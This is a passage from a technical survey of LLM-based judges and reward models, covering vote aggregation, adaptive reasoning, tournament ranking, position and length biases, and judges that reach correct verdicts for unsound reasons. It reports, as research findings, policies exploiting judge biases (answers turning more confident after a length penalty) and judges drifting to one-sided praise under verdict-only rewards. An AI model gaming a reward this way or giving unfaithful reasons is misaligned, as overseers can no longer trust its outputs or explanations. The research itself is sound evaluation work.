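The gain from reasoning also depends on the subject. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the same Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and code. On safety and knowledge questions, it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. In the failures they examined, the judge had broadened the question and considered irrelevant factors.

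### Several judgments and a vote

Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent. If it judges a pair five times and the majority wins, the verdict is right whenever at least three of the five judgments are:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.7^k\, 0.3^{5-k} = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 \approx 0.84$$

Three votes would give 78%, and nine would give 90%.

Repeated judgments by one model are rarely that independent, because some pairs mislead it more often than not. Voting reduces occasional errors but makes the model less accurate on those pairs. Suppose the judge is right 90% of the time on 60% of pairs and 40% of the time on the rest, for an average of 70%. Five votes raise its accuracy on the first group to 99% but lower it on the second to 32%, so its overall accuracy is 72%. With a very large number of votes, overall accuracy would fall to 60%, because the majority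 would be wrong on every pair in the second group.

DeepSeek-GRM, the judge by Liu and colleagues that writes its own principles, combines scores instead of counting votes. For each sample, the procedure shuffles the responses, and the judge writes new principles, a critique and a score from 1 to 10 for each response. If S_{i,j} is the score of response i in sample j, its total over k samples is

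$$S_i^* = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}$$

The response with the highest total score across samples wins, which can differ from the result of a majority vote. If response A scores 7, 7 and 4 and response B scores 6, 6 and 9, A wins two of the three samples, but B wins on the total by 21 to 18. Summing also makes ties rarer, since totals over 32 samples can range from 32 to 320.

Some samples contain poor principles or careless critiques. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta reward model, to predict whether a judgment agrees with the preference label. It scores every sample, and only the better half count towards the total. These are the average accuracies over four sets of preference data for the 27-billion-parameter judge:

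| Judgments per input | All scores summed | Better half summed |
|---|---|---|
| 1, sampled | 67.9% | – |
| 8 | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| 32 | 71.0% | 72.8% |

The reported gain from 32 samples without the filter is 3.1 points over the 67.9% in the first row. But voting requires some randomness in the output, and that randomness makes a single sample worse. When the judge picks the most likely token at each step, it scores 69.9% with one judgment. Compared with that baseline, 32 samples improve the score by 1.1 points for 32 times the computation, and eight samples improve it by 0.7. On RMB, 32 samples bring no improvement.

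Filtering samples with the meta model is a better use of compute than drawing more of them. Eight samples with the filter beat 32 without it. Part of this advantage may come from adding a second model's judgment, because the meta model is a scalar reward model with as many parameters as the judge. The filter helps most on questions with checkable answers, where a scalar model trained on the same data was already well ahead of DeepSeek-GRM.

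Using different models as judges is an obvious way to get more independent errors, but it helps less than one might hope. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The usual formula for the number of independent votes that n correlated ones are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

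The correlation among the most accurate judges was 0.56, even across providers. At that level, ten judges would be equivalent to 1.7 independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent votes, and that the panel did little or no better than its best member. It tested judges on whether one sentence follows from another, so the exact figure may not apply to preference pairs.

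### Reasoning only when the judge is unsure

If reasoning changes few verdicts on easy pairs, a judge can save computation by skipping it there, but it is hard to recognise an easy pair without reasoning about it.

*Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes E-GRM, which uses disagreement between quick answers to decide when to reason. The model first answers five times without reasoning, under varied sampling settings. If at least four answers agree, the model keeps that answer. Otherwise it writes several full chains of reasoning, and a small scoring model picks the best one.

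At 32 billion parameters, E-GRM scores 91.5% on RewardBench, 79.2% on RM-Bench and 74.3% on RMB. That is 0.1, 0.1 and 1.3 points above the RM-R1 judge of the same size with the chain of rubrics, which always reasons. Xue and colleagues measured the savings on MATH, the set of competition problems:

| Version | Accuracy | Seconds per problem | Computation (trillion operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full E-GRM | 78.4% | 2.2 | 15.7 |
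| Always reasons | 75.2% | 3.4 | 23.4 |
| Majority vote instead of the scoring model | 72.8% | 2.2 | 15.9 |

Skipping unnecessary reasoning saves 35% of the time and 33% of the computation. The paper's text gives these savings as 62% and 49%, but the 49% is how much more computation the version that always reasons needs. The accuracy figures also call for some caution, because the same 78.4% appears for a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, a 14-billion-parameter model on MATH, and a separate set of 500 problems.

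The savings also might not carry over to judging because a pairwise verdict has only two possible outcomes. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, so four matching answers out of five are good evidence that the model can solve it. But if a judge guesses at random between two verdicts, at least four out of five will match 37.5% of the time. A rule for pairwise verdicts would therefore need more quick answers or a stricter threshold.

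The judge by Wu and colleagues avoids repeated sampling. It checks the probabilities of A and B for its first token and reasons only if they are close together and an unusual amount of probability has gone to other words. The thresholds for both conditions come from the training pairs that the judge got right. The 8-billion-parameter version averages 84.3% over RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, compared with 84.2% when it always reasons, and generates 22.5% fewer tokens. The reduction is 39% on RewardBench but only 6% on JudgeBench, where few pairs are easy. Of 14,632 comparisons, the judge decided 5,687 at the first token and got 214 of those wrong.

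Zhang and colleagues, who compared the two Qwen3 modes, train a separate small network to choose the mode from the text of the prompt and responses. On data like its training data, the network matched or exceeded the accuracy of constant reasoning with about half the tokens. On unfamiliar benchmarks, it did better than switching modes at random. They are concerned that the number of extra tokens reasoning requires varies with the material. With the 4-billion-parameter model, reasoning used 3.4 times as many tokens as a direct verdict on a set of safety pairs, but 11.2 times as many on Magpie Ultra, a general set. A network tuned on the safety pairs could therefore far exceed its token budget on Magpie Ultra. To prevent this, they give extra weight in training to the examples that use the most tokens, which keeps token use within budget but somewhat reduces accuracy.

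### Ranking more than two responses

*Reward Reasoning Model* describes two ways to rank a group of responses with a pairwise judge. In a knockout tournament, the judge compares random pairs and the winners advance, so n responses need n − 1 comparisons. In a round robin, the judge compares every pair, which takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, and the Elo system from chess converts the wins and losses into ratings.

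A knockout needs few comparisons to find a winner, but one bad verdict can eliminate the best response. If the best of eight has a 90% chance of winning each match, it survives all three rounds 73% of the time. A round robin can still pick the best response despite an occasional bad verdict. It also rates every response, which matters when the ratings are used as rewards.

To test both methods, the researchers had the judge choose among eight solutions to each MATH problem. The accuracies below are for the chosen solutions, and the formulas give the number of judgments.

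| Method | Judgments per problem | 7B judge | 32B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 7 | 88.2% | 90.0% |
| Round robin | 28 | 88.5% | 90.3% |
| Knockout, eight votes per match | 56 | 88.7% | 90.4% |
| Round robin, eight votes per match | 224 | 88.8% | 90.5% |

The most compute-intensive method uses 32 times as much compute as the least intensive and scores about half a point higher. For picking one good answer, the knockout is clearly the better use of compute.

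To train a policy, the researchers needed a rating for each of eight responses, so they drew four random opponents for each. That makes 32 matches, more than the 28 in a full round robin, so random opponents save matches only in larger groups. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) gives each response three opponents from those already finished, so a group of 32 needs fewer than 100 matches instead of 496. Because some responses face harder opponents than others, it fits Bradley-Terry scores to the results instead of counting wins.

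### When extra reasoning repays its cost

For **mathematics and code**, reasoning is worthwhile on nearly every pair. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, the 7-billion-parameter judge from *Reward Reasoning Model* scored 90.0%, while DirectJudge, its counterpart without rationales, scored 79.5%. Using sixteen votes raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's score to 93.8%, but raised the 32-billion-parameter judge's score only from 98.3% to 98.6%. Voting is therefore mainly worth considering when the judge is small.

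A direct verdict works better for safety and simple factual questions, and reasoning is better saved for pairs where the judge is unsure. The smaller DirectJudge scored 85.5% on safety, compared with 80.7% for the reasoning judge, though at 32 billion parameters the reasoning judge was about a point ahead.

For **everyday helpfulness**, it is less clear whether reasoning helps. Rationales lowered the 32-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on hard chat questions but raised RM-R1's accuracy on RMB. A developer can test a particular judge by running it with and without reasoning on labelled pairs and counting how many verdicts reasoning corrects and how many it spoils. The test needs many pairs, because at the RewardBench rates that Wu and colleagues found, 300 pairs would yield about 34 corrected verdicts and 20 spoiled ones, and chance alone could produce a gap nearly that large.

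How much reasoning is practical also depends on how the verdicts are used. Spending 27 seconds per comparison is acceptable when evaluating a few thousand answers. In policy training, if the comparisons ran one after another, a round robin among eight responses would take nearly 13 minutes at that rate, and about 3 seconds with direct verdicts. A calibrated judge that gives its verdict in a single pass may be enough for training. However, accuracy per token is not the only consideration, because the judge's reasoning effort also affects what the policy learns.

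## Order effects and surface biases

Swapping the order of two responses can change a pairwise judge's verdict. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) tested models on pairs of formal mathematical proofs, one correct and one incorrect. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the correct proof 85.0% of the time when it came first and 69.7% when it came second. For DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model built to prove theorems, the figures were 94.9% and 9.8%. That model would look excellent on a test that always put the correct proof first, but it would score about 52% with a random order, barely better than chance.

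Judges can also favour a response for being long, neatly formatted or confident. Developers can correct for most of these biases, but correcting for one can strengthen another.

### Measuring position bias

To measure position bias, a developer runs the judge on every pair twice, once in each order. This gives an accuracy for each order, a₁ and a₂, and the share of pairs on which the verdict flips, f. Agreement is 1 − f, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same response both times. Position-consistent accuracy, c, is the share it gets right both times. A pair judged correctly in both orders counts twice in a₁ + a₂, and a flipped pair counts once, so

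$$c = \frac{a_1 + a_2 - f}{2}$$

A judge that is 75% accurate in each order can be right in both orders on anywhere from 50% to 75% of pairs. It reaches 75% if it makes its mistakes on the same pairs both times, so that no verdict flips, and falls to 50% if it never misjudges the same pair twice, so that half the verdicts flip. If its mistakes in the two orders are independent, the figure is about 56%.

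A judge can therefore be equally accurate in both orders and still be inconsistent. The 8-billion-parameter J1 judge scores 59.2% in one order and 58.4% in the other on PPE Correctness, yet it reverses its verdict on 36.8% of the pairs. A large gap between the two scores, however, does show inconsistency. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports this gap for several trained judges. On an instruction-following test, the 7-billion-parameter judge from *Reward Reasoning Model* scored 75.8% in one order and 29.6% in the other. RM-R1 judges of the same size averaged gaps of about 5 to 6 points over six tests.

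High agreement between the two orders can also mislead. *FormalRewardBench* reports 98.4% agreement and 0% accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and concludes that the model consistently selects the wrong proof. But if agreement meant printing the same letter in both orders, a model that always printed A would produce much the same figures. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by translating each letter back into the response it stands for before comparing verdicts. On HelpSteer3, two of the judges tested, GRAM-R² and RewardAnything-8B, score 72.7% and 72.9% in the original order, but 57.8% and 60.5% in both.

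The chance level for position-consistent accuracy also depends on how a judge guesses. A judge that guesses at random in each order is right in both orders on 25% of pairs, and one that always picks the first response is never right in both. But a judge that guesses once per pair and keeps that choice when the order is swapped scores 50%. The score therefore depends on how consistent a judge is across orders as well as how well it identifies the better response.

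### Why rewarding correct verdicts is not enough

Position matters most when the two responses are close in quality, according to the survey by Pan and colleagues. Xu and colleagues, who built J4R, found a similar pattern in 11 judges. Agreement was high on tests of chat and summaries and much lower on JudgeBench, which has difficult reasoning questions. Judges seem to rely on position when they can't tell which response is better.

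An outcome-only reward does little to correct position bias. Suppose the better response comes first in half the training examples. A judge that picks the first response whenever it can't tell which is better will be right half the time on those pairs. Choosing at random would get the same average reward, so the reward doesn't discourage the bias.

Under ordinary GRPO, the judge learns nothing from the pairs on which its position bias is strongest, because GRPO relies on differences in reward between attempts at the same pair. If the judge picks the first response in all eight attempts, every attempt earns the full reward when the better response comes first, and none does when it comes second. In both cases, the eight rewards are identical.

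### Swapping, ties and consistency rewards

The remedy that needs the least compute is to randomise the order of the responses in the training data. Li and colleagues swap the responses in half of ToolRM's training examples. This adds no compute and prevents the judge from learning that one letter is usually right, but it does not penalise a judge for choosing a different response when the order changes.

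Showing the judge every pair in both orders doubles the number of examples. Whitehouse and colleagues compared this with a single random order when training J1. They also tried a consistency reward, which is 1 only if the judge is right in both orders and 0 otherwise. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter judge:

| Training | PPE Correctness, right in both orders | PPE Correctness, flips | JudgeBench, right in both orders | JudgeBench, flips |
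|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 44.1% | 32.3% | 37.4% |
| One random order | 38.3% | 36.7% | 36.6% | 32.9% |
| Both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% | 42.0% | 27.7% |
| Both orders, consistency reward | 43.9% | 28.7% | 45.4% | 26.0% |

Adding the second order barely changed the results on PPE Correctness, which has 12,700 pairs. It helped more on JudgeBench, but that has only 350. The consistency reward had a clearer effect, reducing flips on PPE Correctness by 8.1 points, while accuracy in each order fell slightly. Of the 8.1 points, about 4.8 became verdicts that were right in both orders, and the other 3.3 became wrong in both.

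If the judge is right with probability p₁ in one order and p₂ in the other, and the attempts are independent, an ordinary reward averages (p₁ + p₂)/2, while the consistency reward, which requires both verdicts to be correct, averages p₁p₂. On a pair the judge can't tell apart, always picking the first response gets no consistency reward, and tossing a coin averages 0.25. Picking the longer response averages 0.5, even if length is unrelated to quality, because the choice doesn't depend on the order. The consistency reward therefore removes the incentive to use position but creates an incentive to use some other shortcut. It also withholds the reward from a correct verdict whenever the judge gets the other order wrong, so sound reasoning sometimes goes unrewarded.

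**Calling disagreement a tie.** A developer can also leave the judge as it is, run it in both orders, and declare a tie when the verdicts differ. This doubles the computation per pair. Suppose a judge is 75% accurate in each order and changes its verdict with the order on 20% of pairs. It is then right in both orders on 65% of pairs, wrong in both on 15%, and the remaining 20% are declared ties. Its accuracy on the pairs it decides is 65/80, or about 81%.

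Whether this counts as an improvement depends on how the developer scores a tie. The judge in the example still scores 75% if ties get half credit, but drops to 65% if they get none. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that a position-swap strategy significantly lowered accuracy for three models on a set of adversarial pairs, by as much as 11.1 points for GPT-4o. Such a loss is expected if ties count as errors. Half credit is easy to give when a judge supplies rewards. Rubric-ARM, the judge by Xu, Liu and colleagues, gives a policy's response 1 if it beats a reference response in both orders, 0.5 if it wins in one, and 0 if it loses in both.

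A pointwise judge scores each response separately, so their order can't affect the scores, though it may give both the same score. At 8 billion parameters, pointwise J1 is right on 53.8% of PPE Correctness pairs and ties on 9.4%, while the pairwise version trained on both orders is right in both orders on only 39.1%. Most of this difference arises because ties, and verdicts that flip when the order changes, get no credit. With half credit for each, the pointwise judge scores 58.5% and the pairwise judge 58.8%. At 70 billion parameters, the same scoring gives 71.9% and 72.6%. On this benchmark, then, the pointwise judge decides more pairs but is no better at finding the right response.

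Order can still matter inside a single response. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested scalar reward models on multiple-choice questions and found that moving the correct option among positions A to D shifted the results by 2 to 28%.

### J4R's joint advantage

J4R deals with the unanimous groups directly. Its algorithm, equivalent-initial-state GRPO, treats the two orders of a pair as versions of the same starting point and compares the judgments across both. A training step works as follows:

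1. Write the judge's prompt twice, once with the better response first (label A) and once with it second (label B).
2. Sample 16 judgments for each order, 32 in all.
3. Give each judgment 1 for a correct verdict or 0 for a wrong one, plus 0.5 for correct formatting or −0.5 for a formatting error.
4. Standardise each reward against all 32 judgments and again against the 16 in the same order, then add the two results.
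5. Update the judge on each judgment with the prompt that produced it, so that it learns to answer A for one order and B for the other.

For judgment i in order ℓ, the advantage is

$$\hat{A}_{i,\ell} = \frac{R_{i,\ell} - \text{mean}(R_{\text{all}})}{\text{std}(R_{\text{all}})} + \frac{R_{i,\ell} - \text{mean}(R_{\ell})}{\text{std}(R_{\ell})}$$

Suppose the judge leans towards the first response. It is right in 12 of 16 attempts when the better response comes first and in 4 of 16 when it comes second, and all its judgments are well formatted. Half of the 32 verdicts are correct, so the first term is +1 for each correct verdict and −1 for each wrong one. The second term depends on the order:

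| Judgment | Joint term | Own-order term | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better response first, right | +1.00 | +0.58 | +1.58 |
| Better response first, wrong | −1.00 | −1.73 | −2.73 |
| Better response second, right | +1.00 | +1.73 | +2.73 |
| Better response second, wrong | −1.00 | −0.58 | −1.58 |

Judgments that are correct despite the bias get the largest positive advantage. If the judge instead picked the first response all 32 times, the own-order terms would be zero, but the joint term would still be +1 in one order and −1 in the other, so the judge could still learn from the pair.

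Xu and colleagues trained CompassJudger-7B in several ways on the same set of about 10,000 pairs. They tested the resulting models on JudgeBench and on ReasoningJudgeBench, their own set of 1,483 pairs covering mathematics, specialist knowledge, multi-step deduction and everyday reasoning. Accuracy here is the share of pairs that a model judges correctly in both orders of the two responses.

| Training | JudgeBench accuracy | JudgeBench agreement | ReasoningJudgeBench accuracy | ReasoningJudgeBench agreement |
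|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 68.9% | 37.7% | 68.6% |
| GRPO, one order per pair, labels balanced | 52.0% | 73.4% | 41.3% | 75.5% |
| GRPO, both orders, 16 rollouts each | 51.1% | 76.0% | 38.8% | 71.6% |
| GRPO, both orders, 32 rollouts each | 51.7% | 77.7% | 42.0% | 78.0% |
| Joint term only | 49.1% | 69.4% | 38.0% | 68.6% |
| J4R, both terms | 56.9% | 81.1% | 45.0% | 80.5% |

J4R does best on every measure and takes half as long to train as GRPO with 32 rollouts in each order. It leads the best alternative by about 17 pairs on JudgeBench and 45 on ReasoningJudgeBench. The joint term alone barely helps. Xu and colleagues explain that it reinforces good judgments in the weaker order too little, because it compares them with the many good judgments in the stronger order.

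Training mostly improved consistency. Averaged over the two orders, CompassJudger's accuracy rose only from 64.7% to 66.3% on JudgeBench and from 53.4% to 54.8% on ReasoningJudgeBench, while flips fell by about 12 points on both. Roughly three-fifths of the pairs that stopped flipping became right in both orders, and the rest became wrong in both.

The larger RM-R1 judge, a 32-billion-parameter model built on a DeepSeek model, scores 46.4% on ReasoningJudgeBench, close to J4R's 45.0%. But RM-R1 gives the same verdict in both orders on only 66.4% of pairs, which implies an average accuracy of about 63% in a single order, compared with J4R's 55%. RM-R1 therefore picks the right answer more often than J4R, although its verdict changes more often when the responses are swapped.

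J4R also needs large groups of rollouts. With 16 rollouts in total instead of 32, its accuracy on ReasoningJudgeBench falls to 40.9%, and using 64 doesn't improve it. Most of the judges described earlier used five to eight rollouts.

Other training methods improve consistency without comparing the two orders in this way. *ReflectRM* (2026) reports that position-consistent accuracy rose by 10.2 points, compared with 3.7 points for ordinary accuracy. *ConsistRM* (2026), which trains a judge on labels derived from the judge's own consistent answers, raised agreement by 1.4 to 5.3 points. Sun and colleagues gained up to 14.8 points in position-consistent accuracy by supervising the judge's reasons.

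### Length and formatting

RM-Bench is the main test of whether a judge can ignore style. Liu and colleagues produced its three styles by having GPT-4o write detailed answers with headings and lists, remove the formatting, and then summarise the plain text. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the easy comparisons and the plainer style in the hard ones, so the gap between easy and hard accuracy measures style bias.

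The table shows RM-Bench scores from *RM-R1* for three of its judges and a scalar model. The last column is the easy score minus the hard one, in points.

| Judge | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Easy | Hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward 8B (scalar) | 69.5% | 60.6% | 54.5% | 95.7% | 89.0% | 46.6% | 42.4 |
| RM-R1 7B, chain of rubrics | 66.6% | 67.0% | 54.6% | 92.6% | 79.2% | 59.7% | 19.5 |
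| RM-R1 32B, chain of rubrics | 75.3% | 80.2% | 66.8% | 93.9% | 86.3% | 70.4% | 15.9 |
| RM-R1 32B, DeepSeek base | 74.2% | 91.8% | 74.1% | 95.4% | 89.5% | 76.7% | 12.8 |

The scalar model does worse than chance when the wrong answer is the more elaborate one. It scores 28.4% on hard mathematics pairs, so a policy trained on its scores could learn to make wrong solutions more elaborate. The reasoning judges are far less sensitive to style, but even the best of them scores nearly 13 points lower on hard pairs than on easy ones.

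The difference in length between the styles varies by subject. In chat, a concise correct answer averages 40 tokens and a detailed one 351, while in code the averages are 503 and 628. Shortening an answer can also remove content readers want. A summary of a mathematical solution may leave out the working, so some of the gap could reflect a reasonable preference for answers that are easier to check.

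*Judging the Judges* distinguishes between these two explanations. When the longer response contained only padding, three models, including Llama, favoured it, with bias scores of +0.24 to +0.44. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and Claude leaned towards the shorter response at −0.12. When the shorter response was incomplete, every model preferred the longer one in 88 to 100% of cases. Developers need to test each judge before correcting for length, because penalising longer responses would make Claude's bias worse.

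### Penalties, controls and confident tone

The simplest correction is to charge the policy for every token it writes. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this with the reward

$$\tilde{R}(x,y) = R(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n_{\text{tok}}}{100}$$

where R is the reward model's score, n_tok is the length of the response in tokens, and λ is 0, 4 or 8. With λ at 4, a 300-token answer loses 12 points and a 200-token answer loses 8, so the longer answer must be worth 4 points more to the reward model to come out even.

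Llama 3.2 3B was trained with GRPO, using four random seeds for each value of λ. The length penalty shortened responses as intended, but the policy also began to express more confidence, and its accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, training changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the shift. Caveats take up tokens, which may be one reason the policy dropped them.

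Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Length and confidence both correlate with a high score, so a policy that can no longer gain reward from one can exploit the other. The experiment used a scalar reward model, and a reasoning judge that checks facts might catch some of the overconfident errors. They also prove that accuracy on a fixed set of responses can't show whether a bias was removed or moved elsewhere, because the trained policy produces responses that differ from those in the set. This result applies to any judge. They recommend training or selecting with the corrected reward, then measuring changes in length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out substitution.

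Style control corrects an evaluation rather than a reward. In its usual form, an analyst adds the differences in length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(s_A - s_B + \gamma^\top(z_A - z_B)\big)$$

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the models that wrote the responses, z_A and z_B hold style features such as length and the number of headings, and γ gives the estimated influence of each feature. The analyst then ranks models by s alone. This can also remove credit a model deserves if its answers are longer because they are more complete.

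Developers can also control style in the data. For ReasoningJudgeBench, Xu and colleagues chose the correct and incorrect answers closest in length, so a judge gains little by relying on length.

**The judge's own model family.** A judge may also favour text that resembles its own. Measuring this requires pairs with known answers in which one response comes from the judge's model family and the other from a different family. The bias is the judge's accuracy when its own family wrote the correct response minus its accuracy when the other family did. A judge that scores 80% in the first case and 70% in the second has a ten-point bias towards its own family. Ordinary benchmarks are poorly suited to this test. In JudgeBench's GPT-4o pairs, and in RM-Bench outside safety, the same model wrote both responses, so a high score there is no evidence that a judge would be fair when comparing its own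 family's responses with another's.

### What longer reasoning changes

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested models with their thinking mode on and off, using 1,000 RewardBench examples with biases such as response order and irrelevant detail. Thinking raised consistency from 83–91% to 91–94%. The lower range excludes verbosity, on which models without thinking averaged only 73.9%.

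On harder questions, reasoning improves accuracy more than consistency. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model, but only R1 reasons at length. On ReasoningJudgeBench, R1 was right in both orders on 58.5% of pairs, compared with 49.3% for V3, but it gave the same verdict in both orders slightly less often (72.9% compared with 74.5%). RM-R1's 32-billion-parameter judge was also less consistent on ReasoningJudgeBench than CompassJudger-32B, although its judgments on JudgeBench were much longer, at about 1,800 tokens each compared with about 210.

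Majority voting with the responses in a fixed order doesn't reduce position bias. If a judge picks the first response 80% of the time whatever it contains, the majority of five votes will favor that response 94% of the time. The bias cancels only if half of the votes use the other order.

Longer reasoning does more to reduce style bias, but mainly where the judge can check the answer. At 7 billion parameters, the RM-R1 judge built on a DeepSeek model scores 68.1% on the hard RM-Bench comparisons, while the chain-of-rubrics judge scores 59.7%. The DeepSeek-based judge leads by nearly 17 points in mathematics but trails by 2.6 points in chat and 7.3 in safety.

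## Correct verdicts with unsound reasons

A judge can choose the better response and still give unsound reasons for the choice. Accuracy tests don't reveal this, even when they swap the order of the responses or control for length, because they measure only whether the verdict is correct.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a request for advertisements. The user wants "powerful ads" for a product called Tips, with the message "play your game in advance to relieve stress" and a "count limit 100". Response A consists of four slogans with hashtags. Response B has three labelled slogans under a heading that specifies fewer than 100 characters. The annotators preferred B. They commented that A never names the product, uses hashtags that don't suit an advertisement, and runs over 100 characters, while B leaves out the idea of playing in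 advance.

Two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3, both chose B. The reasons o3-mini gave were that B's heading mentions the limit, its emoji are appealing, and it separates its slogans clearly. None of these matches any of the four human points, and o3-mini relied on the heading instead of counting the characters. The larger model, o3, wrote that A breaks the limit and omits the product's name, and that B drops the "in advance" wording but follows the instructions better overall. These reasons match three of the four human points. A reward for correct verdicts would score both judgments equally.

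Wang and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", meaning only that the judge was right for the wrong reasons. In AI safety, the term usually describes a model that behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. Nothing in the example suggests that o3-mini intended to mislead anyone.

### How often it happens

Wang and colleagues developed RM-NLHF, which rewards a judge for agreeing with human critiques, after measuring how often judges reach correct verdicts with flawed critiques. They ran several judges on HelpSteer3's validation pairs and compared each judge's critiques with the annotators'. Flawed critiques accompanied 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 44.2% of those from the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge built on a DeepSeek model. In one example, a judge correctly preferred one of two essays on the French Revolution,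 but it cited the essay's structure and called both essays factually correct. A human critic had objected that the other essay wrongly blamed the revolution mainly on the king's weakness.

These percentages are shares of the correct verdicts, not of all verdicts. Gemini picks the right response on about 82% of HelpSteer3 pairs, so it is right with a sound critique on roughly 61%. By the same calculation, the RM-R1 judge is right 65% of the time, and right with a sound critique 36% of the time. Gemini also did the comparing, which may have inflated its own result. On mathematics problems, the same models rarely reached a correct answer by invalid reasoning, as expected, since guessing seldom works there.

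The team behind *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, whose method is called RationaleRM, measures the problem on a finer scale. GPT-5 first rewrites the annotators' comments on a pair as a checklist of three to seven separate faults. The judge lists its five most important reasons. Another model then scores how fully each of the judge's reasons covers each human one, from 0 to 1. Each of the judge's reasons can count towards only one human reason, so a vague complaint that "A ignores the instructions" can't earn credit for every instruction that A ignored. If S_k is the highest total score that such a matching allows on pair k, and H_k is the list of human reasons, the judge's rationale consistency over N pairs is

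$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{S_k}{|H_k|}$$

In the advertising example, o3 scores 75% and o3-mini scores 0%. Over 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs, the best of 19 models reached only about 40%. On these pairs, o3-mini's score was almost half of o3's, although their verdicts were about equally accurate. The comparison between models is more informative than the scores themselves, because it is hard to say how bad 40% is without knowing how well one annotator's reasons would match another's.

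### What outcome-only training does to the reasons

Training a judge only on its verdicts can make its reasons worse. The table gives results for RationaleRM and for STEP-GRM, Chen and colleagues' judge, which also learns from verdicts on individual criteria. For STEP-GRM, the starting point is the model after supervised training.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Verdict reward only | Reasons rewarded too |
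|---|---|---|---|
| RationaleRM, match with human reasons, HelpSteer3 | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| RationaleRM, match with human reasons, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| STEP-GRM, match between its criteria and human ones | 30.2% | 27.4% | 35.3% |
| STEP-GRM, correct verdicts on matched criteria | 58.6% | 54.3% | 65.8% |
| STEP-GRM, correct final verdicts | 72.8% | 74.9% | 76.7% |

With a verdict-only reward, STEP-GRM's final verdicts improved by about two points while its verdicts on single criteria got worse by four points. Chen and colleagues and the RationaleRM team used different base models and training data, so their agreement gives the finding some support. But Chen and colleagues adopted the RationaleRM team's measurement method, and both tests rely on HelpSteer3's human comments.

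The RationaleRM team also sorted the judge's reasons by type of flaw. One-sided praise, which commends one response without comparing it with the other, rose from 17.8% to 62.0% of reasons under the verdict-only reward. This share fell to 0.05% when the reward also covered reasons. Praise is easy to write once a judge has picked a winner, and a verdict-only reward gives the judge no incentive to write anything harder.

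Wang and colleagues conclude that the judge stops doing laborious checks and relies on easier cues. That is plausible, but another explanation fits some of the data. The Qwen3 models they trained can reason at length before answering, and the score covers only the list of reasons in the answer. A judge could count the characters in both advertisements, choose correctly, and then write a cursory summary. The summary would be of little use to a reader, but the verdict would still rest on real checking.

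### Rewarding agreement with human critiques

The most direct remedy is to reward the judge for making the points that people made. In RM-NLHF, GPT-5 mini extracts the core arguments from the human critique and the judge's critique, leaves out minor quibbles, and computes an F1 score between them. Suppose the annotator made four core points and the judge made five, three of which match. Precision is 3/5, recall is 3/4, and F1 is 0.67. A score above 0.5 counts as sound. With R_reasons equal to 1 for a sound critique and 0 for any other, a correct verdict earns

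$$R = 1 + \lambda R_{\text{reasons}}$$

A wrong verdict earns 0, however good the critique. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and the judge attempts a pair eight times. Four attempts reach the right verdict with sound reasons, two reach it with unsound reasons, and two are wrong. The rewards are 1.5, 1 and 0, their mean is (4 × 1.5 + 2 × 1)/8 = 1, and their standard deviation is

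$$\sqrt{\frac{4 \times 0.5^2 + 2 \times 0^2 + 2 \times 1^2}{8}} = \sqrt{0.375} \approx 0.612$$

The advantages are therefore +0.82, 0 and −1.63. A verdict-only reward would give all six correct attempts +0.58, as in the ocean example.

RationaleRM multiplies the two rewards instead of adding them, so a correct verdict with no matching reasons gets zero reward. The table shows the rewards for this group under each of the three rules, assuming all four sound attempts get the same reward.

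| Attempts | Verdict only | Bonus for reasons | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four right, sound reasons | +0.58 | +0.82 | +1.00 |
| Two right, unsound reasons | +0.58 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| Two wrong | −1.73 | −1.63 | −1.00 |

The product rule discourages a correct verdict with unsound reasons as much as it discourages a wrong verdict. This puts more pressure on the judge to give sound reasons, but it also makes the checker's errors more damaging.

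Like JudgeLRM's graded reward, a reward for sound reasons lets the judge learn from groups in which every verdict is right. If the checker finds the reasons sound in four of eight correct attempts, those four get an advantage of +1 and the rest get −1, however small λ is. The update from such a group therefore depends entirely on the checker's assessments.

RationaleRM's reward for reasons also depends on their order. It is the average precision, a measure borrowed from search engines:

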